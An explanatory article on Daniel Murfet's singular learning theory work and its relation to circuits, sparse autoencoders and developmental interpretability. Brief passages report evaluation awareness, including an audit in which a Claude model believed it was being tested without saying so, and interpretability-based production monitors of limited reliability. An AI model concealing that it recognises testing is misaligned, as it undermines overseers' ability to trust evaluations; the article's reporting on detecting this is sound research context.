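# Daniel Murfet on singular learning theory and mechanistic interpretability

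## What do mechanistic interpretability and singular learning theory each study?

Daniel Murfet is a mathematician who studies neural networks with singular learning theory (SLT), a geometric theory of Bayesian learning. He supports mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts that compute it and testing them by intervention. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, a joint podcast interview with his colleague Jesse Hoogland, he argued that one of the field's main tools has no mathematical foundation connecting it to generalization (how well a network predicts on data it did not train on). He thinks SLT can help supply that foundation.

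Murfet came to the subject from algebraic geometry, which he worked on at the University of Melbourne. That field studies the shapes formed by solutions of polynomial equations. He described this history to Filan in 2024, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. The Go-playing program AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws, by Hestness and colleagues, persuaded him that deep learning had real scientific content. Looking for a way into deep learning, he opened *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* by Sumio Watanabe, the Japanese mathematician who created SLT. His first reaction to the idea that geometry is useful for statistics was "that can't possibly be true", and he put the book away for a while before returning to it.

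When Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel later asked him what SLT could say about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, Murfet said he did not think it was useful. The alignment research he could follow as a mathematician seemed far from statistical learning theory. By mid-2023 he had changed his mind and sketched how SLT might describe the way structure grows inside a network, by analogy with developmental biology. Hoogland, Oldenziel, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students developed the sketch further, and the nonprofit Timaeus credited its research agenda to him when it launched. He gave up a tenured post to direct research at Timaeus. In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute were forming a larger nonprofit called Sequent. It is now called Resolution, and Murfet is on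 its founding team.

### Circuits and features

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compare mechanistic interpretability to drawing a wiring diagram. The field mostly studies transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Every layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The updates come from attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLPs, which process each token separately. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation.

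The induction circuit is the standard example. If a text mentions Marta Okafor and the word "Marta" appears again a page later, a model with an induction circuit will predict "Okafor" next, even if that name never appeared in its training data. The circuit uses two kinds of attention head. If each name is a single token, a head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Okafor" holds the information that "Marta" preceded it. At the second "Marta", a head in a later layer compares the current token with those records, finds the match at "Okafor", and raises the probability of "Okafor" as the next token.

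Researchers can test this explanation with an ablation, in which they replace a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and measure how the network's predictions change. If the explanation is right, removing either head should harm predictions on repeated text much more than on text without repetition. Removing unrelated heads should have little effect on predictions for repeated text.

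The test has known weaknesses. Ji and colleagues point out that the size of the effect depends on what replaces the missing output, which components researchers remove together and how they score the predictions. Some networks also contain backup heads, which compensate when another head fails, so removing an important head alone can have little effect.

Other work in the field starts from activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. Training sets the network's parameters, or weights, which then stay fixed from one input to the next. Researchers usually hypothesise that activations are built out of features, which are directions in the space of activations that each correspond to a recognisable property of the input, such as the text being in French. Summarising the field's working consensus for Murfet and Hoogland, Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive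 Revolution, said that networks pack features in densely by giving them directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. As a result, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time reveals little about how the network works.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this packing. It is a second network, trained on activations that researchers have recorded from one place in the model over a very large amount of text. Its first half turns each activation vector x into a much longer list of coefficients f₁, f₂, …, nearly all of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum,

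x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where the directions d₁, d₂, … form a dictionary that stays the same for every input. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the use of many nonzero coefficients, which pushes the SAE towards directions that can each do a lot of explaining alone. A researcher then reads the passages on which a given coefficient is large and tries to say what they have in common. That last step is interpretation, and one can test it by adding the direction to the model's activations, or taking it away, and seeing whether the output changes as the label would suggest.

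### Why neural networks are singular

SLT begins with the parameters. A statistical model assigns a probability distribution to every setting of its parameters; for a language model, this is a distribution over the next token given the preceding text. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. This matrix records how strongly small parameter changes affect the predictions, and if it is positive definite, every direction of change has an effect at leading order. A model that fails either condition is singular.

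Many textbook results assume regularity. One is that a Bayesian's beliefs about the parameters settle into a bell curve around the single best setting as data accumulate. This theorem does not cover neural networks because they are singular. The obstacle is degeneracy, which means that a network's parameters can be changed without changing what it computes.

Some of this freedom is routine. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Double all the weights going into the unit (and its bias), halve the weights coming out, and the network computes exactly what it did before. Any positive factor works in place of two. This freedom exists at every parameter setting, whatever the network has learned, and Murfet calls it boring. It is enough to prove that the network is singular, but he agreed with Filan that if there were nothing else, nobody trying to understand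 real networks would have much reason to care. (He does not dismiss it entirely. He suspects that a similar scaling freedom inside attention heads affects which functions they tend to learn.)

The interesting degeneracy depends on the solution. About the smallest network that shows this has one hidden unit and two parameters, and computes b·tanh(ax) from an input x. Watanabe's early examples were networks of this type with more units. If the true relationship in the data is y = tanh(x), only two settings fit perfectly, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. Each is isolated, so any small change to the parameters makes the predictions worse. If the true relationship is y = 0, the network fits perfectly whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the perfect solutions form two lines that cross at the origin. Along either line, one parameter is free. At the origin, either parameter can change, but not both at once. The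 network is the same in both cases, so the difference in freedom comes entirely from the data.

Murfet describes geometry as the study of constraints like these. Requiring "F = 0 or G = 0" is the same as requiring FG = 0, which gives the crossing lines. Requiring both corresponds roughly to adding the constraints, as in F² + G² = 0. A loss function built from highly structured data combines many constraints in both ways.

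Murfet therefore distrusts the familiar pictures of a loss landscape as a smooth bowl. They plot the loss over a two-dimensional slice of a space with millions or billions of dimensions, and with probability one, a random slice misses the degeneracy that matters for generalization. On The Cognitive Revolution, he called the pictures "maximally misleading" about that degeneracy. He said the sets of parameters with equal loss look more like many planes intersecting in complicated ways.

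### Measuring degeneracy

The landscape is that of the population loss, the model's average error over the whole process that generates the data. Training instead uses the empirical loss, the average over a finite sample. Nobody observes the population loss of a real language model, since that would take every text the process could produce. Researchers can estimate it, and they can calculate it exactly for some very small networks with artificial data. Murfet and his colleagues calculated it exactly for a toy model that Anthropic built to study superposition.

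The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters near a given solution. Call the solution w\*, and suppose it is a local minimum of the population loss. Choose a small tolerance ε and ask what volume of nearby parameter settings has a loss within ε of the loss at w\*. Call this vol(ε). As ε shrinks the volume shrinks too, and up to logarithmic factors it does so as a power of ε:

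vol(ε) ~ ε^λ.

The exponent, λ, is the LLC. Wang and Murfet give an equivalent interpretation in bits. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter setting twice as close to optimal.

Murfet gave Filan an example that uses sums of squares. Suppose a model has ten parameters and, near one solution, its loss exceeds the minimum by x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀². The parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a ten-dimensional ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to (√ε)¹⁰ = ε⁵, so λ = 5. At a different solution, the sum might include only x₁ to x₈, leaving the last two parameters free. The near-optimal settings then form an eight-dimensional ball of radius √ε, extended by a fixed amount in the two free directions. Their volume is proportional to (√ε)⁸ = ε⁴, so λ = 4. Halving ε cuts the volume by a factor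 of 32 at the first solution and 16 at the second. The second solution is more degenerate and, in the theory's sense, simpler.

In a regular model the LLC, λ, is always half the number of parameters. In other models it can differ from half the number of parameters that affect the output, because parameters can cancel each other and because the loss can rise more slowly in some directions. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the loss is (u + v)². Both parameters affect the output, but they can cancel, so the near-optimal region is a strip of width proportional to √ε and λ is ½ rather than 1. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power contributes ¼ to λ, while one in which it rises as the square contributes ½. In the one-unit network above, λ is 1 when the target is tanh(x) and ½ when the target is zero. For the zero target, the loss near the crossing point behaves like a²b²,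 and the volume shrinks like √ε · log(1/ε), which includes one of the logarithmic factors mentioned earlier.

Singular learning theory uses this exponent rather than some other measure of flatness mostly because of its role in Watanabe's theorems. Together with the loss, it determines how much weight a Bayesian posterior gives to the region around a solution (through the free energy formula). It also sets the rate at which Bayesian generalization error falls as data accumulate.

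Calculating λ exactly is hard. Miki Aoyagi has done it for deep linear networks, which multiply matrices with no nonlinear units between them. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) extends bounds to singular points that an earlier formula did not cover. For language models, researchers have to estimate λ. They start from the trained parameters and sample many nearby settings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to ordinary gradient steps. Then they measure how much the loss rises on average and rescale the result. A larger rise means a more constrained solution. Murfet said in 2024 that the absolute values for language models were most likely wrong, and that he put more trust in how the estimates change during training.

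### Three descriptions of one network

In the model that completes "Marta" with "Okafor", an SAE describes the activations in terms of which features are present when the model reads the second "Marta", and how strongly. A circuit describes the model's components and their connections, here an early head that records the previous token and a later head that uses the record. SLT describes the parameters around the solution that training reached. For instance, one can freeze every weight outside the later head and ask how much the head's own weights can vary before the loss goes up. Murfet and his colleagues use a version of the LLC restricted in this way.

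The result is a number, from which we cannot tell that the head performs induction. Ji and colleagues point out more generally that geometric measurements alone cannot identify the computation behind a change in geometry. However, interpretability researchers still assemble circuits largely by hand, one task at a time, while a computer can repeat the geometric measurement for every component and every saved stage of training.

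Murfet sees the approaches as complementary. He likes an analogy he heard from an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, that understanding a graph means understanding both its nodes and its edges. He himself is betting on the parameters, because all the information in a trained model is ultimately stored there.

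## What does Murfet think circuits and sparse autoencoders leave unexplained?

In the 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Murfet called himself "a big fan" of the SAE work at Anthropic and Goodfire, and said he did not see SAEs and his own approach as "in a struggle". His one criticism was that, as far as he knew, no mathematics connects SAEs to generalization. He added that someone may yet develop it, and that Timaeus might work on it.

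The worry is easiest to see when a model keeps training. Suppose a company maps the induction circuit in a base model, and every ablation gives the expected result. The company then trains the model on programming tasks for several weeks using reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes). Afterwards, the two heads may do exactly what they did before, or they may also do something new, such as matching variable names. Other heads may also have taken over most of the copying. The map is compatible with all of these outcomes, because it describes one fixed setting of the weights.

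An SAE's dictionary has the same limitation. Its training uses only activations from a frozen model and does not account for how much data the model trained on, or for the ways its weights could move without raising the loss. So a dictionary can summarise well what a model represents today without carrying any information about which representations further training will leave unchanged. Murfet guessed that the structure is quite stable in practice, but he lacks a theoretical reason to expect it.

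### Olah's reply

Murfet put this concern to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who did much of the early work on circuits. According to Murfet, Olah thinks that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) probably repurposes representations and circuits the model already has. Murfet added that Anthropic's comparisons of features before and after fine-tuning are consistent with this. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists a preliminary note from February 2025 on making such comparisons with crosscoders. These are relatives of the SAE that can learn one dictionary for two models, so researchers can see which features the models share.

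Recruitment is a sensible guess, because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and reusing a feature usually takes a smaller change than building a new one. But a claim about which parts are reused doesn't settle the safety question, which is usually about behaviour. Suppose a model has a feature for requests about explosives that leads to a refusal, and fine-tuning reconnects it so that it leads to a helpful answer. Comparing the features before and after would show this one intact, and only comparing the connections would reveal the change.

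Murfet agreed that researchers can reasonably answer his question by checking, but he doubted that checking leads to the high level of assurance people might want from a safety argument. Checks cover only the kinds of further training that somebody has tried. Elsewhere in the interview he said that labs might use as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. A short fine-tuning run is weak evidence about what that much training would do to a circuit.

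### An algorithm behind the number

Murfet thinks interpretability researchers are already studying generalization, whether or not they describe it that way. Generalization error is a number, but if it is low, there should be a reason, which may be that the network has learned an algorithm that reflects the data-generating process. On his account, interpretability researchers are looking for that algorithm, so they study the same subject as learning theorists but want a different type of answer.

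Labenz gave an example where the difference matters. Small networks can learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers have found that these networks use at least two algorithms, one based on trigonometry and another known as the pizza algorithm. Researchers can find out which one a network learned by taking it apart, but not by checking that its error on unseen sums is low, because both algorithms give the right answers.

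A circuit diagram may correctly describe how a network adds. Murfet wants a foundation that would also explain why the training data led the network to this algorithm and not the other, and on which new inputs the algorithm will keep working. He does not think a theory can promise good performance on all inputs from outside the training distribution, which "could be absolutely anything".

### A list of circuits without a ranking

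When Filan asked in 2024 what SLT could do about existential risk from AI, Murfet began with an argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that a system's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment. Murfet explained this in terms of training data. Separately trained models tend to learn similar representations, and what they have in common is mostly their data, so structure in the data probably determines much of the structure in the model. Some patterns explain far more of the data than others. Arithmetic, for example, appears wherever people count things. Safety training also works by changing the data, for instance by adding human ratings of the model's answers, but the patterns it adds may be less fundamental, and the model may learn them less deeply. If the data then shift, as they do between training and deployment, the model may lose its shallower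 structures in order to maintain its performance.

Murfet said that someone who had found every circuit in such a model would still be looking at "a big list of circuits", with no way to tell the deep ones from the fragile ones. For example, the list might include a circuit for carrying digits in addition and another that triggers refusals of dangerous requests. Ablating the first would ruin the model's sums, and ablating the second would make it answer requests it used to refuse, so both clearly matter on the inputs the researcher chose. But if a customer then fine-tuned the model on a million bookkeeping records, nearly every record would exercise the addition circuit and none would exercise the refusal circuit. Nothing in the new data would penalise losing the refusal circuit, and the researcher could not have learned this from the ablation scores.

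The general picture has little evidence behind it so far, as Murfet told Filan. In support, he cited deep linear networks, which learn the strongest patterns in their data first and the weaker ones later. That result is about the order of learning in very simple networks. It doesn't show whether what a network learns first also survives longest under new data, which remains an open question.

Olah's recruitment hypothesis also complicates the argument. Pre-training text is full of people arguing about what is right, dangerous or rude. If fine-tuning mostly recruits existing circuits, safety training may attach refusals to structure about as deep as arithmetic. Filan described a related optimistic view, which he tentatively attributed to the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, among others, that the key to alignment is somehow in the data and people have to work out how to use it. Both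 sides of this disagreement still need a measure of how deep a given structure is.

### The λ/n theorem

SLT does have a theorem of the kind that SAEs lack. Watanabe proved that when a Bayesian learner has seen a large number n of samples, its average generalization error is approximately

L₀ + λ/n,

where L₀ is the irreducible loss and λ is the learning coefficient. Take the two solutions from the earlier example, with λ = 5 and λ = 4. After 1,000 samples the first has an excess error of 0.005 and the second 0.004. The first would need 1,250 samples to do as well as the second does with 1,000.

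This error belongs to an idealised predictor, which averages the predictions of every parameter setting according to its posterior weight. For a single setting drawn from the posterior, which is closer to what engineers measure on a test set, the excess is (λ + ν)/n. The new quantity ν is called the singular fluctuation. It reflects how the losses on individual samples vary as the parameters move around within the posterior. (Both formulas are about Bayesian learning, and networks learn by gradient descent, which is a further gap.)

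The theorem connects a geometric quantity, which researchers can try to estimate, to the error on new data. But it does not rank circuits by robustness. It assumes that the new samples come from the same process as the old ones, whereas Murfet's question about fragile structure is about what happens when the process changes. λ also depends on the data, as in the one-unit network earlier, so its value may change when the data does.

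The λ in the theorem is also a single number for the whole network. Even the LLC restricted to one attention head measures only how well the head tolerates changes to its weights on the current data, which is a kind of robustness, and maybe an important one. Murfet and his student Will Troiani showed, in a setting based on Turing machines, that the learning coefficient can favour programs that tolerate errors in execution over shorter programs that do not. Murfet speculated to Filan that backup heads in language models reflect a similar preference. But tolerance to damaged weights is different from tolerance to new data. A redundant circuit that the new data never exercise could disappear along with its backups.

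Another concern is that the theorem is exact only in the limit of infinite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that for networks with very many parameters, the approximation could be far off at any realistic amount of data, with errors perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. Murfet regards this as an empirical question. The related free energy formula worked surprisingly well at fairly small sample sizes in the toy model of superposition, but he considers it open whether it holds for large language models.

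That is a fair position, but it weakens the contrast he draws with SAEs. He said that empirical checks on SAE features may not give high assurance, but at the scale where assurance matters, SLT currently depends on empirical checks too. Murfet hoped to add geometric quantities that would measure how well a structure survives particular changes in the data, but he did not tell Filan that SLT could already separate deep structures from shallow ones. In the later interview, Hoogland described the link to in-distribution generalization as a starting point for a theory of what happens out of distribution.

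### Skalse's objection

Joar Skalse, another AI safety researcher, challenged SLT on ordinary in-distribution generalization, where it should be strongest. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, describes a Bayesian learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to the fourth degree. The learner meets SLT's assumptions, yet it tends to choose a more complicated polynomial over a simple one that fits the data, because of how its parameters encode the two functions. A low learning coefficient therefore does not guarantee simplicity in the everyday sense. Skalse concluded that the real explanation of why neural networks generalize must lie in how their parameters map to functions, and that SLT's general theorems reveal little about that map.

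In the discussion under the post, Murfet agreed that the two notions of simplicity differ. Kolmogorov complexity, the standard formal version of the everyday notion, is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The learning coefficient is closer to the number of bits needed to refine a parameter setting that is already almost right. In a badly designed learner, that refinement can take few bits near a strange function and many near a sensible one.

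He then separated two questions. The first is how it is possible at all for a network with 500,000 parameters to learn from 50,000 images of handwritten digits and do well on new images, when classical rules that penalise every parameter suggest it should overfit. Murfet thinks SLT comes close to settling this, apart from the problems about infinite data and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular do so well on the datasets people care about. He conceded that SLT has no deep answer to this. It reduces the question to why λ and ν are low for those networks on those datasets, which he said he did not know much about.

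This leaves less disagreement than the post's title suggests. Skalse called the polynomial example pathological, and accepted that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real neural networks and that Murfet's reduction is not trivial. Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that SLT does not ignore the map from parameters to distributions, because λ depends on it. That is true, but the general theorems do not determine the value of λ for a transformer trained on English, which is all Skalse's criticism requires.

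Murfet also admitted that he had met people who believed SLT had resolved the second question, and he accepted Skalse's criticism of how its supporters had presented it. At that point, he valued the theory as a way to understand phase transitions and emergent structure, which might eventually help explain generalization. Skalse also thought it would probably be useful for that.

### SAEs and circuits in 2026

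The field has changed since Murfet made these criticisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, sets out the field's unsolved problems. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In that work, adding a direction to the activations of a Claude Sonnet model did better than more complex methods.

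Anthropic's own team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has turned from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models towards work that can help with safety now or within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. New models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Translating activations into text has gone better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The method resembles an SAE with English in place of the dictionary. During an audit of Claude Opus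 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Anthropic also continues to research SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June includes a new variant that averages over turns of a conversation.

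Monitoring avoids part of Murfet's objection, because a circuit map does not have to stay accurate through training if someone analyzes the model again after every update. But monitoring does not help predict what the next round of training will do. Lindsey lists anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment among the things Anthropic needs from interpretability, which is close to what Murfet was asking for.

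Researchers at Goodfire have questioned whether networks need untangling. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are legible without first training an SAE. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a companion result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9% in models that route each token through only some of their MLPs.

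If Cammarata is right, the criticism of SAEs matters less, because fewer people will need them. The unranked list is still a problem, since a neuron can be easy to interpret and still vanish in the next round of training. But part of Cammarata's evidence comes from watching neurons change during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In the finished network, the neuron seems to detect unrelated things, but its training history shows how they are connected.

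## Why does Murfet want to study how circuits form during training?

Murfet hopes that a circuit, like the "do it yourself" neuron, will be easier to understand once we know its history. He and three co-authors proposed a research programme on this basis in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023). They compared it to developmental biology, which explains an adult organism by following the main steps of its growth from an embryo. They hoped to find the sort of regularity in networks that exists in mice, whose organs fit together in the same way even though no two mice are identical.

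Hoogland also gave a practical reason on The Cognitive Revolution. A large model has billions of parameters, but if it formed through a much smaller number of distinct changes, understanding those changes would be easier. There are far too many training steps to study each one, and the 2023 post proposed phase transitions as the unit of study instead.

### From data to weights

As Hoogland described the underlying argument, the data determine the geometry of the loss landscape, the geometry determines the path training takes, and that path determines which structures end up in the weights. Murfet gave Filan a similar account and added that structures that form early influence later ones.

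The one-unit network from earlier, which computes b·tanh(ax), is small enough to show every link. When the target is tanh(x), the point a = b = 0 is not a solution, but the gradient of the loss is zero there. A run that starts close to this point barely moves at first, then speeds up and moves toward one of the two perfect solutions. If we change only the data, so that the target is zero, the same starting point is already close to a perfect solution and training barely changes the weights.

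Murfet's general claim, from dynamical systems theory, is that the points where the gradient is zero shape the paths around them. Training tends to approach such a point, slow down, and leave in a particular direction. These points are everywhere in a large network, and he said their combined effect is not well understood.

If the chain holds, a circuit's history may show which pattern in the data it formed in response to and which earlier structures it was built from. Murfet would eventually like to use this knowledge to intervene in training. Biologists can change how an embryo grows by adding the right morphogen (a substance that steers development) at the right time, and he thinks something similar may be possible with training data.

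The analogy is imperfect because evolution has selected embryos to develop in a repeatable sequence, and neural networks have no such history. Researchers therefore have to check whether the same stages recur from one training run to the next.

### Trading loss against complexity

SLT makes a definite prediction about the order of changes in a Bayesian learner. The free energy F of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of its posterior weight, so the learner puts most of its belief in the region where F is lowest. Watanabe showed that after n samples, to leading order,

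F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss at the best solution in the region and λ is the LLC there. The second term comes from the volume formula. With n samples, the data can hardly distinguish parameter settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The volume of settings that close to the best one is roughly (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of this is λ log n.

Suppose solution A has λ = 4 and a loss 0.01 higher than solution B, which has λ = 5. A's extra loss adds 0.01n to its free energy, and B's extra complexity adds log n to its own. At n = 100 these penalties are 1 and 4.6, so A has about 37 times the posterior weight of B. The weights are equal near n = 647. At n = 1,000 the penalties are 10 and 6.9, and B has about 22 times the weight of A. This shift in posterior weight from A to B is a phase transition, and it happens without either solution changing.

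This calculation ignores lower-order terms, including a constant that depends partly on the prior. If that constant favoured A by 1, the crossing would be delayed to about n = 764. Murfet told Filan that the constant was not negligible at the sample sizes he and his colleagues had used in experiments.

### Why grokking is atypical

Moving from A to B lowers the loss but increases complexity. The free energy can also fall when a solution becomes simpler and its loss stays the same. If A and B had equal losses, A would have n times the weight of B after n samples, so more data would favor A more strongly.

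Grokking seems to be a transition of this second sort. A small network learning modular arithmetic first memorises the sums in its training set. Much later, when its training loss is almost as low as it can get, it switches to an algorithm that also works on new sums. Murfet called this "not typical", and thinks people have read too much into it. It requires several solutions that all fit the training data almost perfectly, so it can only happen at the very end of training. He expects that models more often start with a simple, high-loss solution and move to a more complex and accurate one.

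Hoogland gave an example that runs in the opposite order to grokking. He and his colleagues trained transformers to predict y from x after seeing several pairs generated by the same linear rule. If training includes only a limited number of rules, memorising them gives the lowest loss, but some models learned a general regression method first and memorised the rules afterwards. Murfet added that in many runs the model never memorised the rules. These are small synthetic tasks, so Murfet's view of what is typical rests more on the theory than on a survey of real models.

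### Pentagons and hexagons

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau, Murfet and colleagues tested the formula on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. Its weights assign each input an arrow in the plane. The network represents all six inputs when the arrows form a hexagon, but only five when five arrows form a regular pentagon and the sixth has length zero.

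The pentagon has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.0687, and the hexagon has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.0482. The hexagon's λ is higher because growing the sixth arrow constrains its two coordinates and one bias, which were all free before, and each adds ½ to λ.

The researchers generated ten datasets at each sample size and drew samples from the posterior. The formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 600, and they observed it between 600 and 700. (Below about 400 samples they had trouble classifying the shapes, so the comparison means little there.)

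They then trained the network on 1,000 examples with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method. The loss plateaued at values that matched the shapes they had calculated, and the drops between plateaus came with rises in the estimated λ. But they never saw training go from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though 1,000 examples were more than enough for the posterior to make that switch. Instead, training moved from the pentagon to a variant that outputs a small constant for the missing input. This variant has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss, 0.0618, so on the leading terms a Bayesian learner would never choose it over the hexagon.

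Chen and colleagues suggest that the switch to the hexagon may be very unlikely at any one training step. They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: every transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, but some Bayesian transitions never occur in training. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two.

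### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

In the Bayesian theory, transitions happen because n grows. In those training runs, n stayed at 1,000 and only the number of steps grew, so training time takes the place of n by analogy. Murfet told Filan that going from one to the other is "not a theoretically justified step". The 2023 post conjectured that most of what researchers call phase transitions in training are phase transitions in SLT's sense. It also acknowledged that physics has no such concept for a single particle, which is the counterpart of a single training run. The argument for a connection was that the same loss landscape shapes both Bayesian learning and training.

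Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, reviewed the post by Hoogland and colleagues and called the programme one of the most interesting in the field. Kosoy said it still had two gaps, including this one. It needs a version of SLT for gradient descent or another feasible algorithm, because exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable. It also needs an account of what makes neural network architectures special, which is close to Skalse's objection. Kosoy also doubted that phase transitions should be the main thing to study, because SLT might explain generalization with or without them.

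Murfet did not reply to Kosoy under the post, but he told Filan that the question about SGD would come to seem "a little bit academic" if the LLC kept tracking structures that other tests confirm. The LLC describes how the loss responds when the weights change, which is informative whether or not training resembles Bayesian updating. So it seems right that researchers can use the LLC as a measurement without settling the theory, but that doesn't justify using the free energy formula to predict which circuit a training run will form next.

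### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the LLC in this way in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a language model with about three million parameters, two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and estimated its LLC throughout training. Murfet came up with the idea of dividing training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, where the LLC briefly stops rising or falling. The team then looked for changes within each stage.

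| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and begins to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop, and the LLC falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model gets better at using earlier text |
| After 17,000 | The team found no significant change |

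The components that later made up the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared directions during the second stage, when neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns showed any measurable sign of the circuit. So the circuit began forming thousands of steps before it could work, and ablation at that time would probably not have revealed it.

Other random seeds gave similar divisions, which eases the worry about repeatability. But the team drew the boundaries first and then looked for changes that matched them. Since something is nearly always changing during training, some matches could be coincidences. The team also could not fully explain why the LLC fell in the third stage, when it should rise under the standard Bayesian account. They leave it to future work to establish a causal link between degeneracy and development. The 2025 journal version of the paper omits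 the word "Drives" from its title.

They found two longer falls in the LLC of a second transformer, a model with about 50,000 parameters that learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. As the LLC fell, many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero. The model kept improving on ordinary inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, so a model can evidently become simpler, as measured by the LLC, without becoming more robust.

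### Smooth loss curves in large models

Filan objected that the loss curves of large language models look smooth, without the plateaus and drops expected from phase transitions. Murfet agreed that the concern was reasonable and said nobody yet knew whether the theory's phases matter in very large models. He guesses that most transitions are local to some of the weights and some of the data. While one part of the model is stuck at a plateau, another may be steadily memorising the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that nobody really expects to see hundreds of clear steps in a large model. In 2024 he also reported preliminary results showing broadly similar stages in GPT-2 Small, which is much larger than the model in the table.

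Local transitions would explain the smooth curves, but they make the hypothesis harder to test. Researchers can choose a subset of weights and a subset of data in a huge number of ways, and some choice will probably show an abrupt change at almost any time. Hoogland and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the programme could fail for a similar reason, if transitions are so frequent that researchers cannot sort the important ones from the rest. They wrote that it could also fail for the opposite reason, if most structure forms gradually and only a few large changes, such as the formation of induction heads, are transitions.

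John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented that the case was stronger than the post made it sound. He argued that between transitions, a model changes slowly enough for people to extrapolate where it is heading. Transitions matter most for safety because that extrapolation fails there.

This is a reason to look for transitions, provided researchers can detect them in time, even if much of a model's structure forms gradually. Murfet did not answer Wentworth directly. Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, asked whether one could see a transition coming. Murfet replied that training and test performance are lagging indicators, and that the learning coefficient had changed earlier in the toy model. He did not know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

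### Following individual attention heads

If transitions are local, they have to be measured locally. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, again including Murfet, returned to the small two-layer language model and measured each attention head separately, holding all other weights fixed.

The heads' LLC curves started out similar and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, put the heads into groups that matched what they do, with induction heads in one group, for example, and previous-token heads in another. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with high LLCs, while heads that carry out a simple algorithm such as induction ended with low ones. The memorising group consists of every head that did not fit another category,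 which makes the match slightly less impressive, but ablations mostly support the label.

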